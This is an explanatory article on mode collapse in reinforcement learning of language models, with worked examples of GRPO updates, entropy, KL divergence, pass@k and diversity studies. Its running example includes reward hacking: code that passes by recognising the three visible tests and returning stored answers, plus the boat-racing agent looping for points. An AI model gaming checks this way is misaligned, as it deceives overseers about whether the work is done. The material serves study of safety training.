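# Mode collapse in reinforcement learning and its consequences for safety training

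## How reinforcement learning trains a language model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. AI developers apply it to large language models after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning often leaves a model with only one way of earning reward, even when several would earn as much, which researchers call mode collapse. Mode collapse matters for safety training because the algorithm learns from the model's own attempts and can correct only the behaviour that appears in them.

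### Policies, rollouts and rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. A policy is the model viewed as a probability distribution over what it does or writes in a given situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines a policy more generally as a function from each state to a distribution over actions. For a language model, the state is usually the prompt and the action is the entire answer.

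A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy. A chat model's rollout is one answer, while a coding agent's may be hours of commands and file edits. The reward is the number the grader gives to the rollout.

Take a coding task: write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The grader runs three tests, which the model can see, and pays a reward of 1 if the code passes all three and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model has four strategies open to it, with these (illustrative) probabilities before training:

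| Strategy | What the code does | Reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | Sorts the list and takes the middle | 1 | 30% |
| Method B | Finds the middle by repeated partitioning, with no full sort | 1 | 15% |
| Visible tests only | Recognises the three test lists and returns stored answers | 1 | 5% |
| Failing code | Gets at least one test wrong | 0 | 50% |

Programs that use the same method count as one strategy, so two programs that both sort the list belong to method A even if they share no variable names. The policy's expected reward is 0.5, the combined probability of the three strategies that pass.

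The visible-tests program is useless to anyone who wants a median, yet it receives the same reward as the correct programs. Earning reward in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known early case in a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without ever finishing the race. Automatic graders for language models have the same weakness in a milder form. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a grader as a noisy channel with two error rates, one for rejecting correct answers and one for accepting incorrect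 ones. Accepting the visible-tests program is an error of the second kind, and the grader will repeat it every time a program uses the same trick.

### One policy-gradient step

The algorithm's aim is to raise the expected reward, the sum over all possible answers of probability times reward. Nobody can list all possible answers, so the algorithm needs a way to estimate from a few samples how each parameter of the model affects that sum. A standard identity provides it. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, which turns the gradient of the sum into an average over the policy's own samples:

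$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(R(y) - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big]$$

Here π(y) is the probability of answer y, R(y) is its reward, and ∇ log π(y) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make y more likely. The baseline b is any number that does not depend on the answer. Subtracting it makes the estimate much less noisy. It does not change the estimate's average, because probabilities always sum to one, so a uniform push on all of them cancels out. When b is the policy's average reward on the task, R(y) − b is the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout scored than that average. The update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

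Algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate that average. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual choice when ChatGPT appeared, trains a second network of similar size to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper substitute, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, describe as the dominant recipe for training on automatically checkable tasks. GRPO samples a group of G rollouts for one prompt and compares them with one another. The advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation:

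$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a group of four on the median task contains one program by method A, one by method B and two that fail. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.5, and each reward is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The two passing programs get an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and the two failing ones get −1. (Some code divides by G − 1 instead of G when computing the standard deviation, which would give advantages of ±0.87; *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things the estimate depends on.) GRPO then applies each rollout's advantage to every token in it, including tokens that did not affect the outcome.

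A toy policy can illustrate the step. It has one adjustable score per strategy, and a strategy's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. The step is the step size times the average of advantage times direction over the four rollouts. With a step size of 0.4, each passing rollout adds 0.1 to its strategy's score and each failing rollout subtracts 0.1. The scores for method A and method B each rise by 0.1, and the score for failing code falls by 0.2. The new probabilities are 34.7% for method A, 17.3% for method B and 42.8% for failing code. No rollout in the group used the visible-tests strategy, so its score did not change, but its probability rose from 5% to 5.2% because failing code's share shrank.

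In a real network, strategies share billions of parameters, so training that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of similar answers. Each step is tiny, and GRPO uses PPO's clipping rule, which stops a sampled output from contributing to an update once the update has moved that output's probability far enough in the intended direction.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that, for 0-or-1 rewards, dividing by the standard deviation makes the GRPO update on one prompt equal the group's standard deviation times a fixed contrast. The contrast is the average direction of the correct rollouts minus that of the incorrect ones. With k correct rollouts out of G, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, so an evenly split group gives the largest update for a given contrast. If all four programs pass or all four fail, the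 standard deviation is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt in that round. This happens with a group made up of method A, method B and two visible-tests programs. (Code that divides by the standard deviation adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.)

The rollouts in a group often all succeed or all fail, and the group then produces no update. From the recorded solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset, Bay and Yearick calculated that this would happen in 44% of groups of eight. The figure is only a rough guide, because it describes one dataset at one level of ability and would shift as a model improved.

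After the update, the algorithm samples new rollouts from the changed policy and repeats the cycle. Training on rollouts from the current policy is called on-policy training. DeepSeekMath's main run was close to on-policy, with 64 rollouts per question and a single update before sampling again. Lambert describes the common algorithms as derived as on-policy methods but slightly off-policy in practice, because developers often take one to four gradient steps on each batch and may generate rollouts with a slightly outdated copy of the model.

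Sampling from the current model during training can improve the results. *DeepSeekMath* also compares fine-tuning a model with 1.3 billion parameters on correct answers sampled from the starting model with fine-tuning it on correct answers sampled from the model as it changed. The two methods performed alike early on. The second was clearly better later, by which time the starting model and the changed model were writing noticeably different answers.

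### Entropy, KL divergence and pass@k

Three measurements come up constantly in research on these training runs. Policy entropy measures how spread out the policy's probabilities are:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln \pi(y)$$

If the four strategies on the median task each had a probability of 25%, the entropy would be ln 4, or about 1.39. The starting policy in the table, at 30%, 15%, 5% and 50%, has an entropy of 1.14. A policy that always used one strategy would have an entropy of zero. Entropy doesn't depend on reward, so probability spread over failing programs counts as much as probability spread over good ones. Training software also tends to compute entropy token by token and average the results, so the average reflects variation in variable names and comments as well as in strategy.

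The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. In language-model training the comparison is usually with the reference model, the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Suppose training halves the probability of failing code, from 50% to 25%, and makes each passing strategy one and a half times as likely as before. The divergence is 0.75 × ln 1.5 + 0.25 × ln 0.5, which is about 0.13. Swapping the two policies gives 0.14, so their order matters. The formula above averages over the trained policy's outputs. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) notes that there are too many possible texts to compute the average exactly, so practitioners estimate it from rollouts.

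Many training runs include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from the reference model. Training then maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, where the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. DeepSeekMath's run used a β of 0.04. With that value, the shift just described would incur a penalty of about 0.005 and raise the expected reward by 0.25, so the penalty would hardly restrain it. Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common with the move to automatically checked rewards, and that many developers of reasoning models switch them off entirely.

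Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k rollouts succeeds. If each rollout passes independently with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. For the starting policy on the median task, p is 0.5, so pass@1 is 0.5 and pass@2 is 0.75. In practice p is unknown, and plugging an estimate into the formula gives a biased answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual remedy, which is to generate n rollouts, count the c that pass, and compute the fraction of all possible sets of k rollouts drawn from the n that contain at least one success.

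$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The group with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0 contains six possible pairs, and only one of them consists of two failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 5/6, or 0.83. That is higher than this policy's true value of 0.75, but other groups of four will contain fewer passes, and over many groups the estimates average exactly 0.75. Plugging the observed pass rate into the simple formula would give an average of 0.69.

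The gap between pass@1 and pass@k can be large. On a set of 164 programming problems, Chen and colleagues' Codex model solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. Pass@k also counts any output that the grader wrongly accepts as a success, such as a program that passes only the visible tests on the median task.

### Different rewards for the same loop

This training method works the same way wherever the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Its prediction is the reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced under that name, keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the result, for instance by matching a final answer or running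 tests. Different answers often tie when the checker gives only 1 or 0, as the first three strategies do on the median task, but they seldom tie exactly under a reward model, because its scores are graded.

Safety training is meant to remove harmful behaviour or instil wanted behaviour. Some of it trains the model to imitate good examples, but much of it uses the same reinforcement learning loop, with a reward that favours the wanted behaviour. Lambert cites safety as an early and popular application of RLHF, which developers used to make models both helpful and harmless.

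A safety-minded developer could add hidden tests to the median task, so that a program that only recognises the three visible lists gets a reward of 0. Take a group with one rollout from each strategy. Without the hidden tests, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0, and the visible-tests program has an advantage of +0.58, the same as the two correct programs. With the hidden tests, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, and the visible-tests program has an advantage of −1, so the next training step makes it less likely.

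## What mode collapse is and how it shows

Mode collapse happens when training concentrates a policy's probability on one strategy at the expense of others that earn as much reward, or nearly as much. A mode is a region of the policy's possible outputs that has high probability or earns high reward. On the median task, each mode is one strategy. Suppose training raises the probability of method A from 30% to 88% and lowers that of method B from 15% to 1.5%. Programs that use either method pass all the tests, so favouring A over B earns no extra reward, and the policy has collapsed onto method A.

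Researchers took the term "mode collapse" from work on generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator that tends to produce only a few kinds of picture. Many use the term loosely. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) applies it to any tendency of a policy to concentrate on a single solution, and the essay *Generative AI mode collapse* extends it to the general loss of variety after post-training, including chatbots that steer unrhymed poetry towards rhyme. Such broad uses include some changes that a developer would welcome.

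Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, define collapse more strictly. They take the answers to one problem that reach the right result by valid reasoning, group them by core strategy, and compute the share $q_z$ that each strategy z has of the group. The shares give an effective number of strategies:

$$N = \exp\Big(-\sum_z q_z \ln q_z\Big)$$

If four strategies have equal shares, the effective number of strategies, N, is 4, and as one takes over, N falls towards 1. Collapse has occurred when training substantially reduces N and suppresses some strategies that the starting policy used with non-negligible probability. The suppressed strategies become rare but seldom impossible, because a language model gives almost every text some probability.

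### Narrowing that is not collapse

The table compares the starting policy on the median task with two policies that training might produce, both of which pass 90% of the time. The last column covers every program that passes, including those that only recognise the visible tests.

| Policy | Method A | Method B | Visible tests only | Failing code | Entropy over the four rows of behaviour | Effective number of passing strategies |
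|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 30% | 15% | 5% | 50% | 1.14 | 2.45 |
| Fewer failures, same mix | 54% | 27% | 9% | 10% | 1.13 | 2.45 |
| Collapsed | 88% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 10% | 0.43 | 1.13 |

The middle row shows the intended result of training. Probability has moved from failing code to passing code, and each passing strategy is 1.8 times as likely as before, so their shares of the passing programs are still 60%, 30% and 10%. The bottom row has the same pass rate, but 98% of the passing programs use method A.

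Variety of wording is separate from variety of method. For example, a policy that always uses method A but picks each of three variable names at random from five options can write 125 equally likely programs, so its entropy over whole programs is ln 125, or 4.83. A second policy that chooses evenly between methods A and B but always uses the same names has an entropy of only ln 2, or 0.69. The second policy's entropy is a seventh of the first's, yet only the second still uses method B. (Both have lost the visible-tests strategy.) Training can also settle on one layout and one set of names without changing the choice of method, which Yu and colleagues class as standardisation, not collapse.

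A policy may also narrow because one strategy is better. Suppose the grader timed the programs on very long lists and gave a reward of 1 to method B, which does no full sort, and 0.6 to method A. Dropping method A would then raise the expected reward, and a developer who wrote that reward would want this. Applying the word "nearly" in the definition takes judgement. If method A received 0.98, dropping it would gain at most 0.02 per rollout, and it would be odd to call that convergence on a better strategy, but there is no natural cut-off between the two cases.

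Strategies can also differ in how often they work. Suppose the model attempts methods A and B equally often, and 95% of its attempts at method A pass, against 60% at method B. Every passing program still earns 1. Moving all the attempts to method A raises the expected reward from 0.775 to 0.95, but it also reduces the effective number of strategies among passing programs from 1.95 to 1. Any measure computed only from successful rollouts would record this improvement as collapse. Most of the evidence below has this weakness.

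Whether the visible-tests trick counts as a strategy depends on the purpose of the definition. Yu and colleagues would exclude it, since they keep only successes with valid reasoning and want to know whether training loses good solutions. It counts under a definition based on reward alone, because the grader gives it a reward of 1. The reward-based definition suits safety training better, because the behaviour a developer hopes to find and remove is often an unintended way of earning reward.

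Finally, collapse is a loss of variety within a single prompt, so it can occur even when output varies across prompts. A policy could answer every request about short lists with method A and every request about long lists with method B. Its overall output would include both methods, but each prompt would get only one. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, separates variety within prompts from variety across them with a standard identity. The entropy of the reasoning pooled over all prompts equals the average entropy within a prompt plus the mutual information between prompt and reasoning, which measures how far the prompt determines the reasoning. If short-list and long-list prompts are equally common, the pooled entropy over methods is ln 2, and all of it is mutual information.

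### What entropy detects

Training software usually reports average token entropy, which takes almost no compute to calculate and detects when a policy is becoming more deterministic. However, it measures variety in wording and in ways of failing as well as variety in strategy. Ways of failing can make up most of the measured variety because, as *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out, a task typically has orders of magnitude more incorrect answers than correct ones.

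Yu and colleagues tested whether token entropy indicates how well a model reasons. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on the same 8,000 problems, using GRPO and five related algorithms that affect entropy differently. One of these, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training. When the resulting models always chose the most probable next token, the smaller one still solved 61.0% of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, up from 48.6% before training, and the larger one solved 71.0%, up from 36.0%. The algorithms' ranking by accuracy did not follow their ranking by entropy at either size. At the smaller size, Clip-Cov finished with one of the lowest entropies and the best average accuracy over five benchmarks (27.75%), while KL-Cov preserved more entropy late in training and averaged 23.35%. At the larger size, KL-Cov had the best average accuracy.

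Part of that disorder may be noise. Yu and colleagues ran each algorithm once, and two of their five benchmarks are AIME exams with 30 problems each, where one extra solution raises the score by 3.3 points. The GTPO result is harder to attribute to noise, because a model with almost no token entropy gained 12 points on one of the larger benchmarks at one model size and 35 at the other. Low entropy alone is therefore poor evidence that training has gone wrong.

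It is more informative to compute entropy separately for successful and failed rollouts. If p is the chance of success, the entropy of the policy over complete answers splits exactly into three terms:

$$H(\pi) = h(p) + p\,H(\text{answers that succeed}) + (1-p)\,H(\text{answers that fail})$$

The term h(p) is the entropy of the pass-or-fail outcome and is at most ln 2, or about 0.69. Yu and colleagues derive this identity. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also derives it and uses it to explain why entropy tends to fall as accuracy rises. In that paper's runs, the entropy of failed answers was usually several times that of successful ones, and both were far larger than h(p). Moving probability from failures to successes therefore lowers total entropy even if the mix of successful answers stays the same.

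Suppose the successful answers to a problem have an entropy of 100 and the failed ones 300, and the term h(p) is small enough to ignore. At 40% accuracy, the total is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 300, or 220. If training raises accuracy to 80% and changes nothing else, the total falls to 140. If the measured total is instead 110, the extra drop of 30 must come from narrowing within the groups. If all of that narrowing is among the successful answers, their entropy has fallen from 100 to 62.5. In that case, 80 of the total drop of 110 came from getting more answers right, and 30 came from losing variety among the right answers.

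Entropy does not always fall when accuracy improves. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) analyses a simplified case with a single correct continuation. While that continuation is unlikely and there are few kinds of wrong ones, making it more likely raises the entropy, because the policy moves from near-certain failure towards an even chance. The middle row of the table shows almost no change for a similar reason. Failing code counts as one kind of behaviour there, so removing most of it hardly reduces the spread.

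In Yu and colleagues' experiment, successful answers also had lower token entropy than failed ones. Easy problems produce more successes than hard ones, so the raw comparison is partly between different problems. Yu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison within individual problems, using the 40 to 57 per model on which that model had both succeeded and failed at least eight times. Failed answers had higher average entropy in all 12 comparisons, and the confidence interval ruled out equal averages in 10 of them.

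Variety among wrong answers can be useful, however, because a policy that fails in many different ways may be close to succeeding. *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that RLVR improved a model substantially more often on problems where its wrong answers differed from one another than on problems where it kept making the same mistake. On only 20 mathematics problems for each of two models, *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) found that successes with high entropy were harder to repeat and that failed answers kept alternatives open.

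The entropy of successful answers still reflects differences in wording as well as strategy. Yu and colleagues split it further, into entropy between strategies and average entropy within each strategy. For the policy with the shuffled variable names, the entropy between strategies is 0 and the average within them is 4.83. Only a fall in entropy between strategies is mode collapse, and measuring it requires identifying the strategy each answer uses.

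### Counting strategies

Researchers have tried several ways of deciding whether two successful answers differ. Some use a second language model to group the answers, which works on almost any task but requires an extra model call, and the second model can group answers wrongly. Yu and colleagues used this method and had people check a sample of the groupings. Others choose tasks where a simple rule is enough. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026) uses grid-world games and counts two attempts as distinct if the agent visited different sets of rooms.

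d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark, ModeBench, in which the program that checks an answer also reports which solution it is. ModeBench has five kinds of problem: colouring a graph, combining numbers to reach a target, writing Python functions, solving algebra problems and choosing ingredients under constraints. In the arithmetic and algebra problems a mode is a different route to the same answer, whereas in graph colouring and ingredient choice it is a different valid answer. The method is cheap and consistent, though it works only where the designers can write the rule in advance, and that excludes most of what people ask chatbots.

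Once strategies have labels, one way to measure diversity is to count the distinct successful strategies in K rollouts, but d'Aliberti and colleagues point out that this count rises with accuracy. For example, a policy for the median task might no longer write failing code and use method A 68% of the time, method B 25% and the visible-tests trick 7%. Eight rollouts from it contain 2.34 distinct passing strategies on average, compared with 2.01 for the starting policy, but only because fewer rollouts fail. Its passing programs are more concentrated than before, with the effective number of strategies falling from 2.45 to 2.21.

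d'Aliberti and colleagues instead compute the chance that two correct answers, drawn at random, use different strategies:

$$D = 1 - \sum_z q_z^2$$

This measure, called pairwise correct-mode diversity, falls from 0.54 to 0.47 in the same example. It is 0 if all correct answers use one strategy and 1 − 1/m if they divide evenly among m strategies.

This measure depends mainly on the common strategies. With shares of 60%, 39% and 1%, D is about 0.49, and if the rarest strategy disappears, D drops by only 0.01. The effective number of strategies is somewhat more sensitive to rare strategies, but neither measure can detect a strategy that is absent from the sample. A developer worried about one particular rare behaviour needs a direct estimate of its probability rather than an average over the whole mix.

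### What pass@k detects

Pass@k can be computed without labeling strategies, but on a single problem it can fail to detect collapse because it depends only on the chance of success. The two policies in the table that pass 90% of the time have the same pass@k for every k.

Collapse is visible in pass@k when different strategies solve different problems. Suppose half the problems in a test set can be solved only with method A and half only with method B, and the model cannot tell from the wording which is which, so the two methods earn the same average reward. Before training, the model chooses method A 60% of the time and method B 40%, and carries out either one correctly half the time. Its pass@1 is 0.25, and with 100 tries it would almost certainly solve every problem. After training, it makes no mistakes in execution but chooses method A 99.9% of the time. Pass@1 has doubled to 0.50, but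 pass@100 has fallen from nearly 1 to 0.55, because on the problems that need method B, 100 tries include a correct one only about 10% of the time.

A fall in pass@k at large k can therefore be a sign that training has made useful strategies rare. It isn't proof that they are gone, since a larger k might recover them, and it can't be used to identify which strategies they were. The fall could also have other causes, such as training on one kind of problem making the model worse at another. Token-level variety doesn't prevent strategies from becoming rare. Hamid and colleagues note that the usual entropy bonuses often produce local variation in tokens without producing different overall courses of action.

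### From anecdote to measurement

The term "mode collapse" entered discussion of language models largely through *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong. The post compared two OpenAI models, the original GPT-3 model davinci and text-davinci-002, a later version trained to follow instructions. When users asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply each time, saying in effect that there is no one answer, and it assigned many of the tokens a probability above 99%. Replies from davinci varied widely. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight peak at 42, while text-davinci-002 put much more probability on 97 than on other numbers. The probability of text-davinci-002's most likely number ranged from about 10% to about 70%, depending on how the prompt was worded.

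The post also tested whether raising the temperature, a sampling setting that flattens the token probabilities, would restore the lost variety. At 1.4 it made little difference. At 1.9 the replies followed the same template until they degenerated into incoherent text. The favoured tokens were so much more probable than the rest that uniform flattening did not help. Changing the prompt could help, though. When the prompt presented the task as the output of a Python interpreter, text-davinci-002 produced a flatter distribution of numbers than davinci did.

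The post's original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF. Soon after publication, its author added a prominent correction, because several credible sources had said that OpenAI did not use RLHF for text-davinci-002. OpenAI had said publicly only that it used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method". The observations still held, but they were no longer evidence of what reinforcement learning does. The corrected post still claimed that RLHF can cause mode collapse, and cited two other cases. In one, OpenAI researchers trained a summarising model too hard against a reward model, and it wrote every summary to the same template, including spelling mistakes. The other is an anecdote from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, about a model trained there to write text with positive sentiment, which steered every story it was given towards a wedding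 party.

None of these cases is clearly mode collapse in the strict sense, because nobody outside OpenAI could check what reward, if any, training had given the replies that disappeared. The wedding parties may well have scored higher than any other ending, in which case the model had converged on the best strategy for a badly chosen reward.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) reports a controlled comparison of RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. RLHF coped better with unfamiliar inputs but produced less varied outputs. D'Aliberti and colleagues still cite the paper as evidence that alignment training narrows what a model writes. As before, though, the result is hard to interpret. A reward model seldom gives two answers the same score, so RLHF may have reduced variety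 partly by removing answers that scored worse.

Tasks with a pass-or-fail checker remove most of that ambiguity. d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on each of the five kinds of problem in ModeBench, using three algorithms (GRPO and two related ones) and repeating each run with five random seeds. Solution diversity on held-out problems fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of algorithm and problem type. The largest drop was on Python problems. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, a modified GRPO, it did so for as few as 22.

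Yu and colleagues also found a loss of variety, but a much smaller one. After training, their 3-billion-parameter models kept 83.7% to 99.9% of their original effective number of strategies, and their 7-billion-parameter models kept 85.9% to 96.2%. All the trained models they could score lost some variety, and most lost less than 12%. Several differences between the two studies could account for the gap. Yu and colleagues made a single pass over general mathematics problems and relied on a judge to identify strategies, whereas d'Aliberti and colleagues made eight passes over 384 problems chosen to have many solutions. The severity of collapse evidently depends a great deal on the task and the length of training.

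A smaller experiment clearly separates lost variety from improved accuracy. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a random network of 100 points. They first had it imitate ten random paths for each training pair of points, then rewarded it for any valid path. The variety of its paths fell throughout reinforcement learning, even after it reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs. Its paths for those pairs were already all valid by then, so the later decline could only be a loss of variety among valid paths. The model is tiny compared with any commercial one, but the analysis covers the basic policy gradient method on which PPO and GRPO build.

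The strongest current models also show marked concentration, according to d'Aliberti and colleagues, who tested seven, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. On the first three difficulty levels of ModeBench, these models answered 99.1% of questions correctly, but two correct answers to the same question differed only 23% of the time on average. The most varied model with under 2 billion parameters reached 57%, but answered only 27% of its prompts correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly coloured all 128 of the hardest graphs in that set on each of eight tries, but produced an average of only 1.16 different colourings per graph.

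Sampling more answers barely increased the variety of solutions. With 512 answers per problem, GPT-5.6 Sol produced between one and four kinds of Python solution, under 2% of the several hundred kinds that the checker would accept. Raising the temperature produced more kinds but sometimes reduced accuracy. Pooling answers from two different models covered more kinds than either model alone, because the models tended to produce different solutions.

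These figures show how concentrated the finished models' answers are, but nobody outside the companies can compare them with the same models before reinforcement learning, so how much of the concentration RLVR caused is unknown. The causal evidence comes from before-and-after comparisons on small open models. A reliable model may also reasonably give the same valid colouring every time, since a user who asks for one doesn't need a second.

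### The dispute over pass@k

The best-known result on lost variety uses pass@k. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models (models before reinforcement learning) with the same models after RLVR. Training made a correct answer more likely on a given try. With many tries, however, the base models often solved more of the problems, and the range of problems the trained models could solve tended to shrink as training went on. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. Six popular RLVR algorithms behaved similarly. Distillation, in which a model learns from the answers of a stronger one, did add new patterns of reasoning.

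Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets an upper bound on what current RLVR can achieve. This is a stronger claim than that RLVR reduces variety, and it has been the main point of dispute. A survey from early 2026, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, covers both sides. It cites a formal argument for the bound, which holds that algorithms of this family make no progress on a problem if the base model never produces a correct answer, because every rollout then earns zero reward. Other researchers reject the bound and hold that reinforcement learning can discover and reinforce new solutions if the tasks are novel and the training is long enough. The survey describes the current consensus as a middle view, in which RLVR mostly sharpens the selection among known answers where the base model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour near the edge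 of the model's competence.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) supports that middle view. Its method draws many samples to find problems at the limit of a model's ability, then has a teacher guide the model on a few of them so that some rollouts succeed. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then use the differences in reward. Models trained this way improved on pass@256 more consistently than models trained with plain RLVR, so reinforcement learning does not inevitably lower pass@k at large k. But the first successes came with the teacher's help, which fits Yue and colleagues' observation about distillation.

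Yu and colleagues also measured pass@64 on MATH500 for their trained models. Of the six 3-billion-parameter models, four beat the base model's 92.8%, by at most 0.8 points, and GTPO fell to 85.6%. Of the five 7-billion-parameter models with a reportable score, one matched the base model's 94.8% and four fell below it. Models that kept more of their strategies tended to have a higher pass@64. The rank correlation was 0.81 across the six smaller models and 1 across the five larger ones. This is what one would expect if losing strategies caused the loss of coverage, but the evidence is thin because each algorithm was run only once and four of the smaller models scored within 0.6 points of one another, or about three problems in 500.

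The choice of test problems also matters. Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on a standard mathematics dataset for 20 passes and compared pass@k on three test sets. Without a KL penalty, the trained model was more accurate on problems similar to the training data but did very badly on the much harder Apex 2025 set, so testing only on familiar problems would have shown an improvement.

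## Why reward maximisation concentrates on one strategy

A policy's expected reward depends on how often it succeeds, not on how it divides those successes among strategies. On the median task, a policy has an expected reward of 1 whether it always uses method A, always uses method B, or picks between them at random. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that, on any pass-or-fail task, every policy that puts all its probability on correct answers has the maximum expected reward and a gradient of zero. The reward therefore doesn't favour the collapsed policy, as d'Aliberti and colleagues also note, but it doesn't preserve variety either. The course of training determines which of these policies a model ends up with.

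### One step of exact gradient ascent

The toy policy described earlier, with one adjustable score per strategy, is a softmax policy, and researchers call its scores logits. If strategy i has logit $z_i$, its probability $p_i$ is $e^{z_i}$ divided by the sum of the same quantity over all strategies. Raising $z_i$ slightly raises $p_i$ at a rate of $p_i(1-p_i)$ and lowers every other $p_k$ at a rate of $p_i p_k$. Adding up the effects on the expected reward J gives

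$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i(1-p_i)\,r_i - \sum_{k \neq i} p_i p_k\, r_k = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. This is a standard result, and *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) builds its analysis on it. Exact gradient ascent changes each logit by the step size times this quantity, which is the strategy's probability times its advantage.

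How much a strategy is reinforced depends on its probability, because the policy generates its own training data. In 100 rollouts, a strategy with a probability of 30% appears about 30 times and one with a probability of 10% about 10 times. If both earn the same reward, each rollout has the same advantage, but the more common strategy receives about three times as much reinforcement in total.

Suppose the policy uses method A 30% of the time, method B 10% and failing code 60%, leaving the visible-tests trick aside. The average reward is 0.4. One step of size 1 has this effect:

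| Strategy | Probability | Reward minus average | Change in logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 30% | +0.6 | +0.18 | 38.3% |
| Method B | 10% | +0.6 | +0.06 | 11.3% |
| Failing code | 60% | −0.4 | −0.24 | 50.4% |

Both methods become more likely, but A's probability increases more. The ratio of A's probability to B's rises from 3 to 3 × e^0.12, or about 3.4, although the two methods earn exactly the same reward.

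If training continues in very small steps, the sum of the three logits and the difference between $e^{-z_A}$ and $e^{-z_B}$ both stay constant. These two constants are enough to calculate the whole path the logits take.

| Pass rate | Method A | Method B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (start) | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| 70% | 57.5% | 12.5% | 4.6 |
| 90% | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| 99% | 95% | 4% | 24 |
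| 99.9% | 98.6% | 1.3% | 74 |

Method B becomes more likely at first, while there is plenty of failing code to replace. Beyond a pass rate of about 70%, part of method A's gain in probability comes from B. The logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's rises at a rate equal to the gap between the two probabilities times the failure rate, so the drift towards A weakens as failures disappear. Getting from the start to 99.9% takes about nine times as long as getting to 99%. The drift never reverses, though, and d'Aliberti and colleagues state that in the limit the strategy that starts ahead ends up with all the probability. If two strategies start exactly level, exact ascent keeps them level.

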